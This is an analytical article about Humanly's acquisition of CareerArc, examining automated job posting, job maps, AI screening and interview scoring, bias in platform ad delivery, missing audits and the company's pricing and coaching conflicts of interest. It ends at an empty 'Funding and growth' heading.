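# Humanly's acquisition of CareerArc and the automation of hiring

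## What Humanly bought and what is known of the deal

In October 2026 Humanly bought CareerArc. Humanly, based near Seattle, makes software that chats with, screens and interviews job applicants. CareerArc, a smaller company in Burbank, California, makes software for advertising jobs on social media and on employers' own websites. Stan (2026) reported the purchase in *Humanly acquires CareerArc, adding recruitment marketing to its AI hiring tools*, published on the technology news site The Next Web on 14 October. The article draws on a report by the Seattle start-up news site GeekWire. The price is undisclosed. Nine of CareerArc's 13 employees are moving to Humanly, which employs 50 people. If the 50 does not include those nine, they will increase its staff by 18 percent.

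Humanly gets two products. One turns an employer's open jobs into social media posts. The other, the job map, is a searchable map of the openings on an employer's career site (the part of its website that lists jobs). Humanly will offer both alongside its existing tools for chat, screening and interviews.

CareerArc dates from 2009. Humanly dates from 2018 according to Stan, but *To Prem Kumar, 'AI done right' means putting people first* (2026), a University of Washington Information School profile of Humanly's founder and chief executive, gives 2020. Humanly has raised $52 million and has more than 120 customers, including Microsoft, Domino's and MGM Resorts. CareerArc may well have more customers, since it advertised before the deal that more than 300 hiring teams used its products. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one large employer can have several hiring teams. With 13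 people serving hundreds of teams, CareerArc consists mostly of software and contracts, so what happens to those contracts is one of the more important unknowns in the deal.

### The stages of hiring

Humanly and CareerArc both sell to employers that do what recruiters call high-volume hiring, which means filling many similar jobs, often hourly ones, from large numbers of applicants. A burger chain with 200 restaurants, for example, needs many cooks and cashiers, and people leave those jobs often. CareerArc markets HireSocial, its posting product, to high-volume employers, and Humanly names hospitality, healthcare and logistics among the fields it serves.

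The chain uses an applicant tracking system (ATS), a database of an employer's open jobs and the applications for them. When the manager of the Tucson restaurant loses a cook, she adds the job to the ATS. Nearly every later step reads from or writes to that database.

Hiring starts with attracting applicants. Recruitment marketing means making people aware of an employer's jobs and getting them to apply. Social recruiting is the part done through social media posts, by the company or its staff. An advert on a job board mostly reaches people who are already searching, but a social media post can also reach passive candidates, who aren't looking for a job but might take one. An example is a cook at the diner across the road who would move for better shifts. CareerArc works in social recruiting. Its software picks up the Tucson job from the ATS and posts it, so nobody in the restaurant has to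 write anything.

Anyone who reaches the career site, through that post or otherwise, then has to find the right restaurant among 200. With a job map, the visitor presses a "Find Me" button and the map zooms to nearby openings. CareerArc tells customers that the map updates automatically through an "XML scrape", in which the software reads a machine-readable list of jobs from the ATS, so the employer's engineers have nothing to build. Inspire Brands, the restaurant group that owns Arby's and Dunkin', has one map for all its brands and a separate map for each.

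Humanly already had some products for this stage before October. Its 2026 customer guide lists career pages, a connection to the job site Indeed and a "Talent Network", a database where people who are not yet ready to apply for a particular job can leave their details. Apart from the Indeed connection, these tools mainly help an employer with people who have already found its site. The list does not include automatic posting to social feeds.

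The would-be cook then applies, and the products from this step on are Humanly's. Its application forms include questions specific to the role, visitors to the career site can chat with its software, and a chain without an ATS can use the one Humanly sells.

Screening is the first check of whether an applicant meets a job's requirements. A cook, for example, must be old enough to work the fryer, legally allowed to work in the country and free on Friday nights. Humanly's software can check such requirements by chat, text message, phone or video. It can also score applicants so that the manager sees the most promising ones first. The EU AI Act classifies software that screens applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and its duties for that category start in December 2027, as Stan notes.

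Applicants who pass go on to an interview. If a shift manager conducts it, the software only lets the applicant pick a time. Otherwise, an AI interviewer asks questions by text, voice or video and evaluates the answers. Kumar says Humanly handles about 9,000 job seekers a day, according to the University of Washington Information School.

The Tucson manager then chooses someone and sends an offer, which she can do from her phone with Humanly's app. Onboarding covers the tax forms, the uniform and the first training shifts. Retention means the chain's efforts after that to keep the cook from quitting. Humanly acquired much of what it sells for these last stages. GeekWire describes HourWork, which Humanly bought in 2025, as a tool to onboard, train and retain hourly workers. Anthill, which it bought in 2026, handles messages and feedback between managers and frontline staff. If the cook quits,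 the job opens again in the ATS, and if the chain uses CareerArc's software, the job is posted on social media again.

In its announcement of the 2025 purchases, Humanly quoted Kumar on using AI "from the first hello to onboarding and beyond". CareerArc's products are used just before an employer's first contact with a candidate. With them, Humanly has something to sell at every stage of hiring, although a chain that bought all of it today might still have to use several separate pieces of software.

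### Counting the purchases

Stan calls CareerArc Humanly's fifth acquisition since 2025. It is the sixth in all, counting Humanly's 2024 purchase of Teamable, a San Francisco company that GeekWire described as offering similar AI-assisted recruiting tools.

| Year | Company bought | Count since 2025 | Count in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Teamable | – | 1 |
| 2025 | Sprockets | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | Qualifi | 2 | 3 |
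| 2025 | HourWork | 3 | 4 |
| 2026 | Anthill | 4 | 5 |
| 2026 | CareerArc | 5 | 6 |

The number of acquisitions depends on whether one counts sellers or brands. Hypepotamus, a news site for start-ups, reported that Sprockets bought HourWork in 2024, so HourWork presumably came to Humanly with its parent. Counting sellers makes CareerArc the fourth purchase since 2025 and the fifth in all. Most coverage counts brands and so gives higher numbers.

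Neither method counts Humanly's takeover of customers from the Talent Network run by CareerBuilder, an older job site. Humanly set 30 June 2026 as the date for moving them to its own platform. It calls this a transition and says it is servicing the customers under their existing CareerBuilder contracts. Going by that description, Humanly gained these users without buying a company.

WorkTech's *Humanly’s bold roll-up to become a comprehensive AI Hiring platform* described the three purchases of 2025 as a roll-up, a strategy of buying several small companies and combining their products and customers. Humanly has since made two more purchases. Combining the companies takes longer than buying them and is much harder for outsiders to see.

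### What the companies have not disclosed

Little can be inferred from the missing price, because Humanly also kept the terms private when it bought Anthill, Teamable and three companies in 2025, according to GeekWire. Humanly has raised $52 million in total, $25 million of it in April 2026. GeekWire's list of stories on the company places the Anthill purchase after that round, so the same money may have had to cover two acquisitions as well as the salaries of 50 people. A large cash payment therefore seems unlikely. Private companies often pay partly in their own shares, though, and in that case outsiders would struggle to value the deal even if they knew the terms.

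As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a plan for joining the products. In the obvious design, a CareerArc post or map would bring the cook to the Tucson job, and a Humanly chat window would open and start screening her. It is unknown whether Humanly intends to build that, or whether it would then sell CareerArc's tools separately to employers who screen applicants some other way.

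CareerArc has told prospective customers that they need no IT approval or security review because its software does not touch their internal data. It can say this because lists of open jobs are already public. A merged product would also handle screening answers and interview recordings, which are personal data about applicants, and large employers usually want to know where a supplier keeps such data. Humanly would have trouble making the same promise for that product, which is a reason to expect it to keep offering the posts and maps separately, at least for a while.

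Humanly's earlier deals also suggest that it buys companies before working out the engineering. When it bought Anthill, for example, it promised to keep that platform running "in the near term" while it explored how to integrate it, though this wording commits Humanly to very little.

It is also unclear whether Humanly will keep the CareerArc name. The best precedent is Sprockets. Humanly still used that name throughout the product descriptions in its 2026 guide for CareerBuilder's former users, the year after it bought Sprockets, so it evidently does not hurry to retire a brand that customers know.

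The practical worry for CareerArc's customers is their contract. In 2024 Teamable's *FAQs* told users that they would not have to sign a new one and that their accounts and services would stay the same, with invoices coming from Humanly. CareerBuilder's customers got a stronger promise on price, which Humanly said it would leave unchanged "into perpetuity" for their Talent Network, but they had to learn a new login and interface. CareerArc's customers might reasonably hope for similar treatment, though neither promise covers them and the two differ too much to amount to a standard policy.

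Four CareerArc employees are not joining Humanly. The public figures do not show whether they turned down offers or never received any, or what jobs they did. Their jobs matter to customers. Humanly has its own salespeople and could cover for a lost salesperson fairly easily. But CareerArc's products depend on working connections to more than 80 applicant tracking systems and to social networks that change their rules for automated posting. In a company of 13, only two or three people may have known how to maintain those connections.

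## CareerArc, from job tweets to automated posts and job maps

CareerArc's posting product began on Twitter. In 2009 Gary Zukowski, who ran an IT staffing firm in North Carolina, founded TweetMyJobs, a paid service that tweeted job listings to groups of job seekers. Two years later it had 250,000 users and sent 50,000 to 75,000 tweets a day, according to ERE, a news site for recruiters. CareerArc, then called CareerArc Group, bought it in February 2011. The company planned to link the service's 10,000 Twitter channels to Facebook, where job seekers could also find friends who could introduce them to a hiring manager.

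Before the purchase, the two were separate companies with different founders, although CareerArc also gives 2009 as its founding year. CareerArc put its own name on the service only in 2015, as it told customers in *Introducing The Newly Rebranded, Integrated CareerArc* (David, 2015). TweetMyJobs became CareerArc Social Recruiting, and a second product, CareerBeam, became CareerArc Outplacement. Employers buy outplacement services to help staff they lay off find new work.

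In January 2019, investors led by the private equity firm PeakEquity Partners backed the two products with $30 million. CareerArc (2019) said PeakEquity usually invested in software companies with revenues of $15 million to $50 million, so CareerArc was probably about that size. In 2020, CareerArc sold the outplacement business to Gi Group, an Italian human resources company. The outplacement staff moved too, according to Ju's *CareerArc Outplacement solution is now INTOO USA*. Robin Richards, CareerArc's co-founder and chief executive, became chairman of the renamed business, and a board member from PeakEquity took over running CareerArc. Humanly therefore bought only one of the two businesses that investors had backed in 2019.

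CareerArc then focused on reducing the human work needed to make posts. In April 2024 it bought Lumina, whose software turns job listings into videos. In February 2025 it replaced CareerArc Social Recruiting with HireSocial. The company kept its about 300 existing customers on an Enterprise plan and added a simpler plan, Growth, for employers without social media specialists (CareerArc, 2025).

CareerArc's prices give a rough idea of its size. With annual billing, it charges $834 a month for its Growth plan and $167 for its Starter plan, which includes one user and one profile. If 300 employers paid the Growth price, CareerArc would take in about $3 million a year. Enterprise customers negotiate their prices and may pay much more, but they would have to average $50,000 a year each for revenue to reach the bottom of PeakEquity's range.

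### How a job becomes a post

When the Tucson manager adds her cook's job to the ATS, HireSocial picks it up from the ATS's list of open jobs. Starter customers don't get this connection, so they add links to up to ten jobs themselves. HireSocial also uses material from the employer's career site for posts about benefits or working life there.

The software then writes a caption from the job description and makes an image with the employer's logo and colours. It can turn one set of jobs into hundreds of posts. An administrator, usually a recruiter at head office, can edit the posts or approve 30 days' worth with one click.

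That approval may not involve much reading. CareerArc's 2025 totals work out to an average of nearly 400 posts a month per employer. Checking them at ten seconds each would take more than an hour, while CareerArc advertises that an administrator can fill the month's calendar in seconds. Many posts may repeat the same text on different profiles, which would reduce the checking. But software that writes new text can get a detail wrong, such as the pay or the shift, and an error in the ATS would spread to every post about that job.

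After approval, HireSocial publishes on a schedule. The administrator sets how often it posts to the company's own pages on LinkedIn, Facebook, Instagram and X, and can star urgent jobs to move them up the queue. Recruiters and other employees can connect their personal profiles on LinkedIn and X and choose their own frequency. CareerArc's *Automated social recruiting for continuous hiring* describes how the software matches recruiters' LinkedIn profiles to their jobs in the ATS and posts those openings, while other employees share posts about the company. Employees give permission through a link and never have to log in again, so posts they haven't read may appear under their names. They can pause or disconnect at any time.

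AI writes the captions, plus additional suggestions for starred jobs. CareerArc also calls the graphics AI-powered, although a template is enough to put a logo and brand colours on an image. The remaining steps are ordinary automation: copying the job list, matching recruiters to jobs, keeping the calendar, publishing and counting clicks. Some of this automation is older than the AI captions. RecruitingDaily, a trade site, described a predecessor called Magic Posts, launched in October 2021, which combined jobs, text, hashtags and images with similar tags. A rival could copy the captions most easily, now that good text generators are cheap, but would need longer to build reliable connections to dozens of applicant tracking systems.

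Job maps use the same list of jobs. The Tucson job appears as a pin beside a list that visitors can filter by type of work. After the manager closes the job, the pin should disappear at the next update. CareerArc does not mention AI when describing this product, and looking up addresses and sorting jobs by distance do not require it.

### What the 2025 figures show

CareerArc's *Turning social recruiting data into a smarter hiring strategy*, a review of 2025, reported 1.4 million posts and 4.2 million clicks for more than 300 employers. CareerArc's product page gives exact figures for some of the totals. The averages below divide the totals by 300, so the true averages per employer are slightly lower.

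| Measure | Total in 2025 | Per post | Per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1.4 million | – | 4,700 |
| Clicks | 4,201,294 | 3 | 14,000 |
| Time saved | 230,159 hours | 10 minutes | 770 hours |
| Connected profiles | 7,123 | – | 24 |

Three clicks is a modest result for a post, but an additional post costs the employer almost nothing. Even CareerArc's advertising for the product, *Automated social recruiting software*, shows a dashboard where a fictional employer's best post of the month has only 24 clicks.

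CareerArc's figure for time saved is harder to accept. The company estimates that a recruiter needs 25 minutes to write, illustrate and publish a post by hand. At that rate, 1.4 million posts would have taken about 583,000 hours, more than twice the total it reports. It may count a post that goes to several profiles only once, but it does not explain the difference. A larger problem is that few employers would have written so many posts by hand. The average customer would have had to write about 18 every working day. The software saves time only on posts that staff would otherwise have made, and the number of those posts is unknown.

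CareerArc can at least count clicks directly. The product page calls them "organic job clicks", meaning clicks from unpaid posts, but the review says they led to career sites as well as job listings. Someone who clicks on a story about a company volunteer day may have no interest in working there, and one person can click several times.

CareerArc has not published totals for applications or hires. If one click in 20 led to an application, an average employer would get 700 applications a year from its posts. If one in 200 did, it would get 70. For a chain with 200 restaurants, the higher rate would mean three or four applications per restaurant each year, and the lower rate about one every three years. Some of those applicants would have found the job without the post.

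In a customer testimonial, Applied Industrial Technologies, a distributor of industrial parts, says social media's share of its online applicants rose from less than 2 percent to as much as 20 percent. This is the best evidence CareerArc offers because it measures applicants, but the share could also have risen because job boards brought in fewer people. An unnamed customer quoted in HR Tech Feed's *CareerArc Acquires Recruitment Video Platform Lumina* reported 40 percent more applications on Facebook with Lumina's videos, but didn't give the starting number.

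CareerArc advertises "100x more job clicks" in four months. The only testimonial on the page that mentions four months is from YMCA of the Rockies, which got nearly 2,000 more clicks in that time than in the whole year before. If both claims refer to this customer, it had about 20 clicks in the earlier year, and the multiple is so large partly because the starting point was so low.

The main published figure for job maps comes from the craft store chain Hobby Lobby, which credits its map with more than 59,000 job clicks in 2024. That is about four times what an average HireSocial customer got from a year of posts, though Hobby Lobby is a large employer that CareerArc chose to feature. The clicks are also not equivalent, because people who use the map are already on the career site, and many would otherwise have searched an ordinary list of jobs. The map's benefit is the applicants who would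 have given up on that list, and a click count doesn't show how many there were.

### Who sees the posts

About 6,800 of the 7,123 connected profiles belong to individual employees, so the audience for HireSocial's posts depends partly on whom those employees know. In 2011, Richards was already interested in hiring through people's acquaintances. Economists have studied this for decades, mostly by looking at referrals, where an employee recommends someone for a job.

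Referrals benefit employers. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025), a review of research on social networks, reports ample evidence that people hired through such networks are more productive and stay longer. Employees know what the job involves and which of their friends would suit it. A HireSocial post has much less of this advantage, because it goes to all of an employee's contacts and nobody vouches for the people who respond.

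The drawback of referrals probably carries over better. People tend to know others like themselves, which researchers call homophily. *A Social Network Analysis of Occupational Segregation* (2020) cites survey evidence that Americans' personal networks are highly segregated by race, and a study in which both men and women strongly tended to refer people of their own sex. So a group that already holds most of the jobs in a workplace will hear about more of the new ones.

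The size of the effect depends on the workforce. Suppose that 80 percent of a chain's kitchen staff are men and that 70 percent of each person's contacts are of their own sex. If all the staff post, 62 percent of the people they reach will be men (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If the chain then replaced its staff with people in that proportion, the new staff's posts would reach a 55 percent male audience. In this example, recruiting through employees slows the move towards an even mix but does not stop it.

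Outcomes in real workplaces can be worse than in the example. *Seeing Through Color Blindness* (2020) argues that homophily can lead to unequal hiring even between groups that have invested equally in their skills. It also cites 2013 work by Rubineau and Fernandez in which people's referral behavior segregated jobs more than homophily alone would. HireSocial might reduce that part of the problem, since it publishes on a fixed schedule and employees don't pick whom to tell. But employees choose whether to connect a profile, and an employer could easily end up with posts from head office staff and very few from kitchen staff.

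### What the platforms add

Social media companies also influence who sees a job. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) measured this influence with hundreds of Facebook ads, which cost more than $8,500. Ads for different jobs had the same target audience, and Facebook chose which members of it saw each ad. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75 percent Black.

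Facebook could argue that such differences reflect who is qualified for the work, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed a test to rule that out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They advertised pairs of similar jobs at companies with different proportions of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, a Humanly customer, and Instacart, a grocery service. The two jobs need much the same skills, but about 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. The researchers ran each pair of ads at the same time, with the same budget, for three different audiences.

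When the researchers asked Facebook to find people likely to respond, the ad for the company with more women reached a larger share of women in all nine comparisons, by a statistically significant margin. The gaps narrowed when they asked it to reach as many people as possible, but most remained significant.

LinkedIn did much better, which matters for HireSocial because many of its personal posts go there. Only one of the nine LinkedIn comparisons showed a significant gap, and it was in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. But the samples were small, and the researchers had to infer viewers' sex from the county where each ad appeared. In one run, women accounted for 49 percent of the classifiable views of the Domino's ad and 54 percent for the Instacart ad. A gap of that size could be due to chance, but the test could not rule out a mild skew.

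Later tests on Facebook in Europe found the same pattern. When the campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies with neutral wording and pictures, an ad for pre-school jobs went to an audience that was 79 percent female, according to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have since ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner.

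In the United States, Meta now runs a system that adjusts bids for job ads so that the people who see them more closely resemble the people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the same ads with and without the system. It reduced the difference between the two groups, but advertisers paid more for each person reached.

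These experiments all used paid ads, but HireSocial mainly publishes unpaid posts, so the experiments' percentages cannot be applied to CareerArc's customers. Some of the causes probably still apply. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three: the platform's predictions of who will find an ad relevant, competition that makes some groups more expensive to reach, and differences in how often groups respond. Unpaid posts involve no bidding, so the second cause does not apply, but the other two could still affect a feed that favours posts people are likely to click on. Meta's correction would not help, because it works by changing bids.

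There is little direct evidence on unpaid posts. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared how copies of identical text ranked in feeds on Bluesky, a smaller social network, using nearly 65,000 sets of posts. Copies by authors new to a feed ranked lower, by enough to move a post from fifth place to about seventh. The result does not concern sex or race, and HireSocial does not advertise posting to Bluesky. Still, it shows that the same job post can get different exposure depending on whose profile carries it, even when nobody pays.

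CareerArc's customers can also bring back the problem with paid ads. The company says many of them post for free first and then pay to promote the posts that did best. If a successful post for kitchen jobs got its clicks mainly from men, the employer would be paying to promote it through a system that may skew the audience further.

Pictures can also skew an ad's audience. Ali and colleagues found that changing only the image could greatly change who saw an ad. HireSocial's automatic images use logos and colours, which should be fairly neutral, but employers can upload photographs of their staff. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) found that employers ran many campaigns picturing people of only one apparent sex. A chain that uploads only photographs of male cooks could do the same by accident.

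### Reaching people whom job boards miss

The case for social posts is that job boards have a narrow audience too. Posts can reach people who want work but don't know the restaurant is hiring, as well as passive candidates like the cook at the diner across the road.

CareerArc overstates how many passive candidates are open to a new job. Its main page says that 75 percent of candidates aren't on job boards and that they plan to stay in their jobs for the next two years. CareerArc's *Automated social recruiting for recruiters* puts passive candidates at nearly 70 percent of professionals and describes them as open to new opportunities. People who plan to stay are much harder to recruit than people open to a move, so the 75 percent figure doesn't measure how many people a post could win over. CareerArc also says that 75 percent of passive job seekers have discovered jobs on social media. That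 doesn't show that they applied, but it makes it plausible that posts reach some people whom boards miss.

HireSocial can post through personal profiles on LinkedIn and X, but only through company pages on Facebook and Instagram. Many cooks and cashiers have no LinkedIn profile, and neither do many of their friends. The employee networks that CareerArc promotes most heavily may therefore work better for hiring nurses or engineers than for the restaurant jobs that make up much of high-volume hiring.

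Whether a skewed audience does harm depends on what the posts replace. If the chain keeps its listings on open job boards, nobody loses access to a job because an employee also posted it. The mix of applicants may still change, and people who see a post early have an advantage if the manager hires the first suitable person. If the chain cuts its job-board budget, as CareerArc encourages in its advertising, people outside its employees' networks may never hear about the job.

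A chain with 200 restaurants could settle much of this itself by turning on HireSocial for 100 of them, chosen at random, and comparing applications and hires with the other 100. If it asked applicants voluntary, anonymous questions about sex and race, it could also see whether the posts changed who applied.

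## Humanly, automated screening and interviews

Suppose the cook from the diner across the road sees the Tucson job and applies on her phone through Humanly's software. In SHRM's *Humanly*, an entry in a directory of human resources suppliers, the company describes applying as a simple conversation in the applicant's own language. According to Humanly's *AI Recruiter*, the software replies within seconds by chat, text message or email and can answer her questions about the job.

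It then asks the questions the restaurant chain has chosen. Some, such as whether she is free on Friday nights, are knockout questions, which rule out anyone who gives the wrong answer. Other answers, such as those about her experience, count towards a score. If she qualifies, the software finds a free time in the manager's calendar and books an interview.

The AI interviewer requires no booking. The cook gets a link and can do the interview at midnight after her shift. All applicants for the same job get the same main questions. According to Humanly, the chain can write these questions itself, set the scoring criteria and adjust the interviewer's tone and persona. Humanly's *Build your dream team* offers employers a working link on the same day as a 20-minute call. That leaves little time to work out what makes a good cook, so Humanly presumably relies on its ready-made interviewers, such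 as "Sloane" for jobs in logistics and hospitality.

Humanly launched the video version in July 2025. GeekWire's *Meet your AI interviewer* describes a demonstration in which an animated copy of Humanly's people operations manager interviewed the real manager for a made-up customer support job. GeekWire found the copy realistic but slightly robotic, with no surprise or laughter. One critic on LinkedIn wrote that applicants might not feel heard. Kumar replied that most applicants would otherwise hear nothing, and cited data indicating that only about 5 percent ever reach a human interviewer. That is a good answer when 4,000 people apply for one job, as in Kumar's example, but a weaker one for a restaurant that gets six applications, because the manager could talk to all six applicants.

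### How the software scores an interview

Humanly's *AI Interview Scoring* gives the fullest public explanation of how the scoring works. The software turns the cook's answers into text and compares them with the traits the chain asked for, such as empathy or problem-solving. Answers closer to what the chain defined as good score higher. Humanly trained its models on interviews that human recruiters had reviewed. It also removes names and demographic signals from the early stages of scoring, a practice it calls identity shielding.

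The recruiter sees the score, a transcript, a written explanation and a recommendation on whether the cook should advance. According to Humanly's *AI Recruiting Software for Hourly, Frontline & High-Volume Hiring*, recruiters receive candidates in ranked order. The explanation helps a recruiter check the score against what the cook said, but a language model can write a convincing explanation for an inaccurate score.

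Humanly's *AI Interviewer for High-Volume Hiring* includes a sample scorecard for a candidate called Jordan, who gets five out of five for communication and empathy, four for cultural fit and collaboration, and five for comfort with technology. The scorecard gives an average of 4.33, but the correct average is 4.67. This is probably just a slip in an advertisement, but when a recruiter ranks hundreds of people by such averages, an error of a third of a point can change who gets a call.

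It is unclear whether the way people speak affects their scores. *AI Interview Scoring* says that the software adds data on tone, timing and sentiment to the transcript. The paper also gives recruiters a script for answering questions about fairness, telling people that the system "looks only at the content of what is said". These statements could both be true if the software collects the extra data without scoring it, but Humanly does not say whether that is the case. The answer matters to a cook who pauses a lot because English is her second language. Humanly says its standard format keeps accent and delivery from unfairly affecting the result, but it gives no test data to support this.

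Humanly also does not appear to have published evidence that people with high scores do better in the job. It worked with a linguist and a psychologist to improve "predictive validity" (how well scores predict later performance) but gives no measurement of it. It relies instead on a field experiment on AI interviews that covered 70,000 applicants, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* The researchers ran the experiment with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions, so it can't show whether Humanly's own scores are accurate.

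### Rejection without human review

Humanly's software can almost certainly reject someone on a knockout question before anyone sees the application. Humanly tells employers that it screens every applicant "before a recruiter ever gets involved", advances only those who meet the criteria and records "disqualification actions" in the applicant tracking system. The software might therefore reject a cook who can work three Fridays out of four, even though a short-staffed manager would have hired her. Ordinary online forms with knockout questions have the same problem.

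Humanly is less clear about rejections after an AI interview. *AI Interview Scoring* says the product "allows for human review before any automated outcome moves forward", and its checklist for employers says that a recruiter or manager always reviews final decisions. But the product may not require that review. Humanly also advertises that the AI interviewer advances qualified candidates automatically, but does not say there whether an employer can set a minimum score and have the software reject everyone below it.

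Humanly's *PAIA Manual*, a legal notice for South Africa, lists a right to request human review of decisions based solely on automated processing. The notice restates South African law, so it isn't evidence that Humanly's software makes such decisions, and it gives no rights to the cook in Tucson.

Ranking can have much the same effect as automatic rejection. Humanly uses the example of a job with 400 applicants. If a recruiter reads only the ten highest-ranked transcripts and hires from those, a person has made the final decision, but nobody has considered the other 390 applicants. The recruiter could also read a few low-ranked transcripts, chosen at random, to check for mistakes. Humanly recommends a similar check, in which recruiters compare the software's ratings with their own each week, but busy recruiters buy the product to avoid reading transcripts.

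Hirevue, a competitor, lets applicants opt out of automated scoring. Its *AI scored ranked recommendations* explains that applicants who refuse consent do the same interview, and recruiters review it without a score. Humanly calls its product "consent-first" in its directory entry, but this could mean only that applicants agree to receive messages or to let Humanly record them.

### Bias audits

Humanly does not appear to have published a bias audit of its AI interviewer. The one named outside evaluation covers Humanly's chatbot. FairNow (2024), which sells software for checking AI systems, ran automated conversations with the chatbot to look for biased replies. It judged Humanly's AI governance "high-quality, rigorous, and low-risk" as of the first quarter of 2024.

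This evaluation provides little evidence about the product Humanly sells now. FairNow used invented conversations and finished more than a year before the video interviewer came out. It published no figures, so readers can't tell how many conversations it ran or how large a difference it would have counted as bias. FairNow also wrote up the work as a case study about a satisfied customer. The main risk now is that interview scores favour one group, which can happen even if the chatbot answers everyone politely.

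In *Ensuring Responsible AI*, Humanly also claims regular third-party audits and independent bias reviews in which the chatbot performed "excellently". The public summary has no numbers, and readers have to fill in a form to get the full document.

Other companies publish more about audits of their hiring tools. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for applicants, names the firm that audits the pymetrics hiring test each year and explains the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Humanly's index of its website, which lists the company's main products and policies, includes no such report. Individual customers may have audited their own use of Humanly's software.

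Humanly advises employers to compare pass rates between groups every quarter. A restaurant chain would need to ask applicants separately about their sex and race, and few restaurants have enough applicants to tell a real difference from chance. Humanly could detect a real difference much more easily by combining data from all its customers. If it has done this, publishing the results would be more persuasive than its general statements about fairness.

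### From selling software to supplying candidates

Humanly's funding round of April 2026 was a Series B, usually a start-up's second large round of investment. GeekWire reported at the time that the company, which had mainly sold tools for handling applicants, now also wanted to supply people it had already interviewed, much as a staffing agency does. GeekWire put the market for recruiting software at $14 billion and the market for placing people in jobs at $500 billion.

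Humanly's press release, dated 21 May and reprinted in HR Tech Feed's *Humanly Raises $25M Series B to Help Companies Hire Faster* (2026), announced that customers could pay per candidate or per hire, but gave no prices. *Build your dream team* lists prices for two related services. An AI video interview costs $3 to $30, including screening and scheduling. For $10,000 per job, a Humanly employee finds ten qualified candidates a day.

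The same advertisement compares an average cost of $500 per hire through Humanly with $39,000 through an agency. The agency figure can't be typical of high-volume hiring, since $39,000 is more than many restaurant cooks earn in a year.

The new pricing gives Humanly a financial stake in the results of its own assessments. Under an ordinary software subscription, it earns the same whether the cook passes or fails. If the chain pays per candidate, Humanly earns money only when it judges someone good enough to send, so it has a reason to be lenient. If the chain pays per hire, Humanly benefits from sending people whom managers will accept quickly, even if they soon quit. According to the release, customers "only pay for delivered hiring outcomes", but a chain that pays per candidate could pay for 20 people and hire none of them.

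Customers have some protection because the manager can still turn people down and the chain can stop buying. Staffing agencies have the same incentives, and many promise a refund or a replacement if a new hire leaves early. Humanly's announcements do not mention such a guarantee. A guarantee would be worth more than a low price per hire to a chain that loses most of its new cooks within three months.

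### The database of interviewed job seekers

Kumar wants to build something like LinkedIn's collection of profiles, except that Humanly would already have interviewed everyone in it. GeekWire reported that partnerships with job marketplaces could give Humanly access to an estimated 20 million job seekers within 12 months. At its current rate of 9,000 interviews a day, Humanly would need about six years to interview them all. Humanly also advertises a database of more than 600 million profiles, but it can't have interviewed more than a tiny fraction of those people.

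Interview answers go out of date, especially for hourly work. A cook who was free on Friday nights in May might have evening classes by September. Humanly plans to refresh the database continuously, which would probably mean asking people the practical questions again.

A shared database could also spread mistakes. Today, if one manager misjudges the cook, she can apply to the restaurant next door. If both restaurants use the same stored interview, she could lose both jobs because of one bad score. Humanly has not explained in its announcements whether a second employer would see the earlier score, or whether the software would rescore her answers for the new job. The cook could also benefit, because one interview could put her in front of many employers without any more forms.

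Humanly may now score people who never approached it but left their details with an employer years ago. The Talent Network customers it took over from CareerBuilder are bringing their existing candidate data, and Humanly lists automated candidate scoring among the features the old service lacked. But the candidate records belong to separate employers' networks, and it is unclear whether Humanly may use them in its own database.

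### Coaching the people it assesses

Humanly also launched a coaching product for job seekers in spring 2026. It offers practice interviews with feedback on answers and body language, role-play of pay negotiations, and salary estimates. Humanly had previously sent applicants to InterviewAI, another company's coaching service, which cost $15 a month after a free first month, according to Humanly. Microsoft uses Humanly's AI coach in its hiring programme for neurodiverse people, where candidates practise explaining their thinking before they meet a real interviewer.

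The conflict of interest is easiest to see in the practice interviews. Humanly's *Launching Practice Interviews* tells employers that practice has "the same look and feel" as a real Humanly interview and runs on the same AI interviewers. Candidates get advice on pacing, clarity and filler words. Humanly therefore both assesses candidates and coaches them for the assessment. People who practise may learn what the software rewards without becoming better at the job, and applicants who have never heard of the coaching are at a disadvantage.

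When Humanly announced the InterviewAI partnership, Kumar said that well-prepared candidates give employers "a clearer view of their true potential". This is plausible for candidates who are nervous or have never spoken to an animated interviewer. The claim holds best if every applicant gets the same free practice. If only some do, the scores partly measure who practised. Humanly could test this by checking whether scores predict job performance as well for people who practised as for those who did not.

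Pay creates a different conflict. Job seekers can tell the coach what salary they expect and rehearse how far they would lower that figure in a negotiation. An employer that pays Humanly to fill the job would benefit from knowing both.

Humanly does not appear to have addressed the conflict of interest directly, but its *Privacy Policy* (2026) for the coaching product covers part of it. The policy keeps the coaching service separate from the employers' platform. Humanly promises not to share coaching sessions, interviews or profiles with an employer unless the user asks it to, one employer at a time, through its "skip-the-line" products. Users can delete individual sessions.

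That is a fairly strong promise about data, and it should keep a restaurant from seeing a cook's practice for a salary discussion. Humanly still has a financial interest in both sides. The phrase "skip-the-line" suggests that people who share their material get ahead of those who don't. If so, refusing could hurt an applicant's chances, and other applicants would move back in the queue without knowing why. The policy does not explain how these products work.

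Humanly also promises not to collect data on the race, gender or disability of people who use its coaching. This protects their privacy but makes it harder to check whether the coaching, or the faster route to employers, helps some groups more than others.

### Funding and growth

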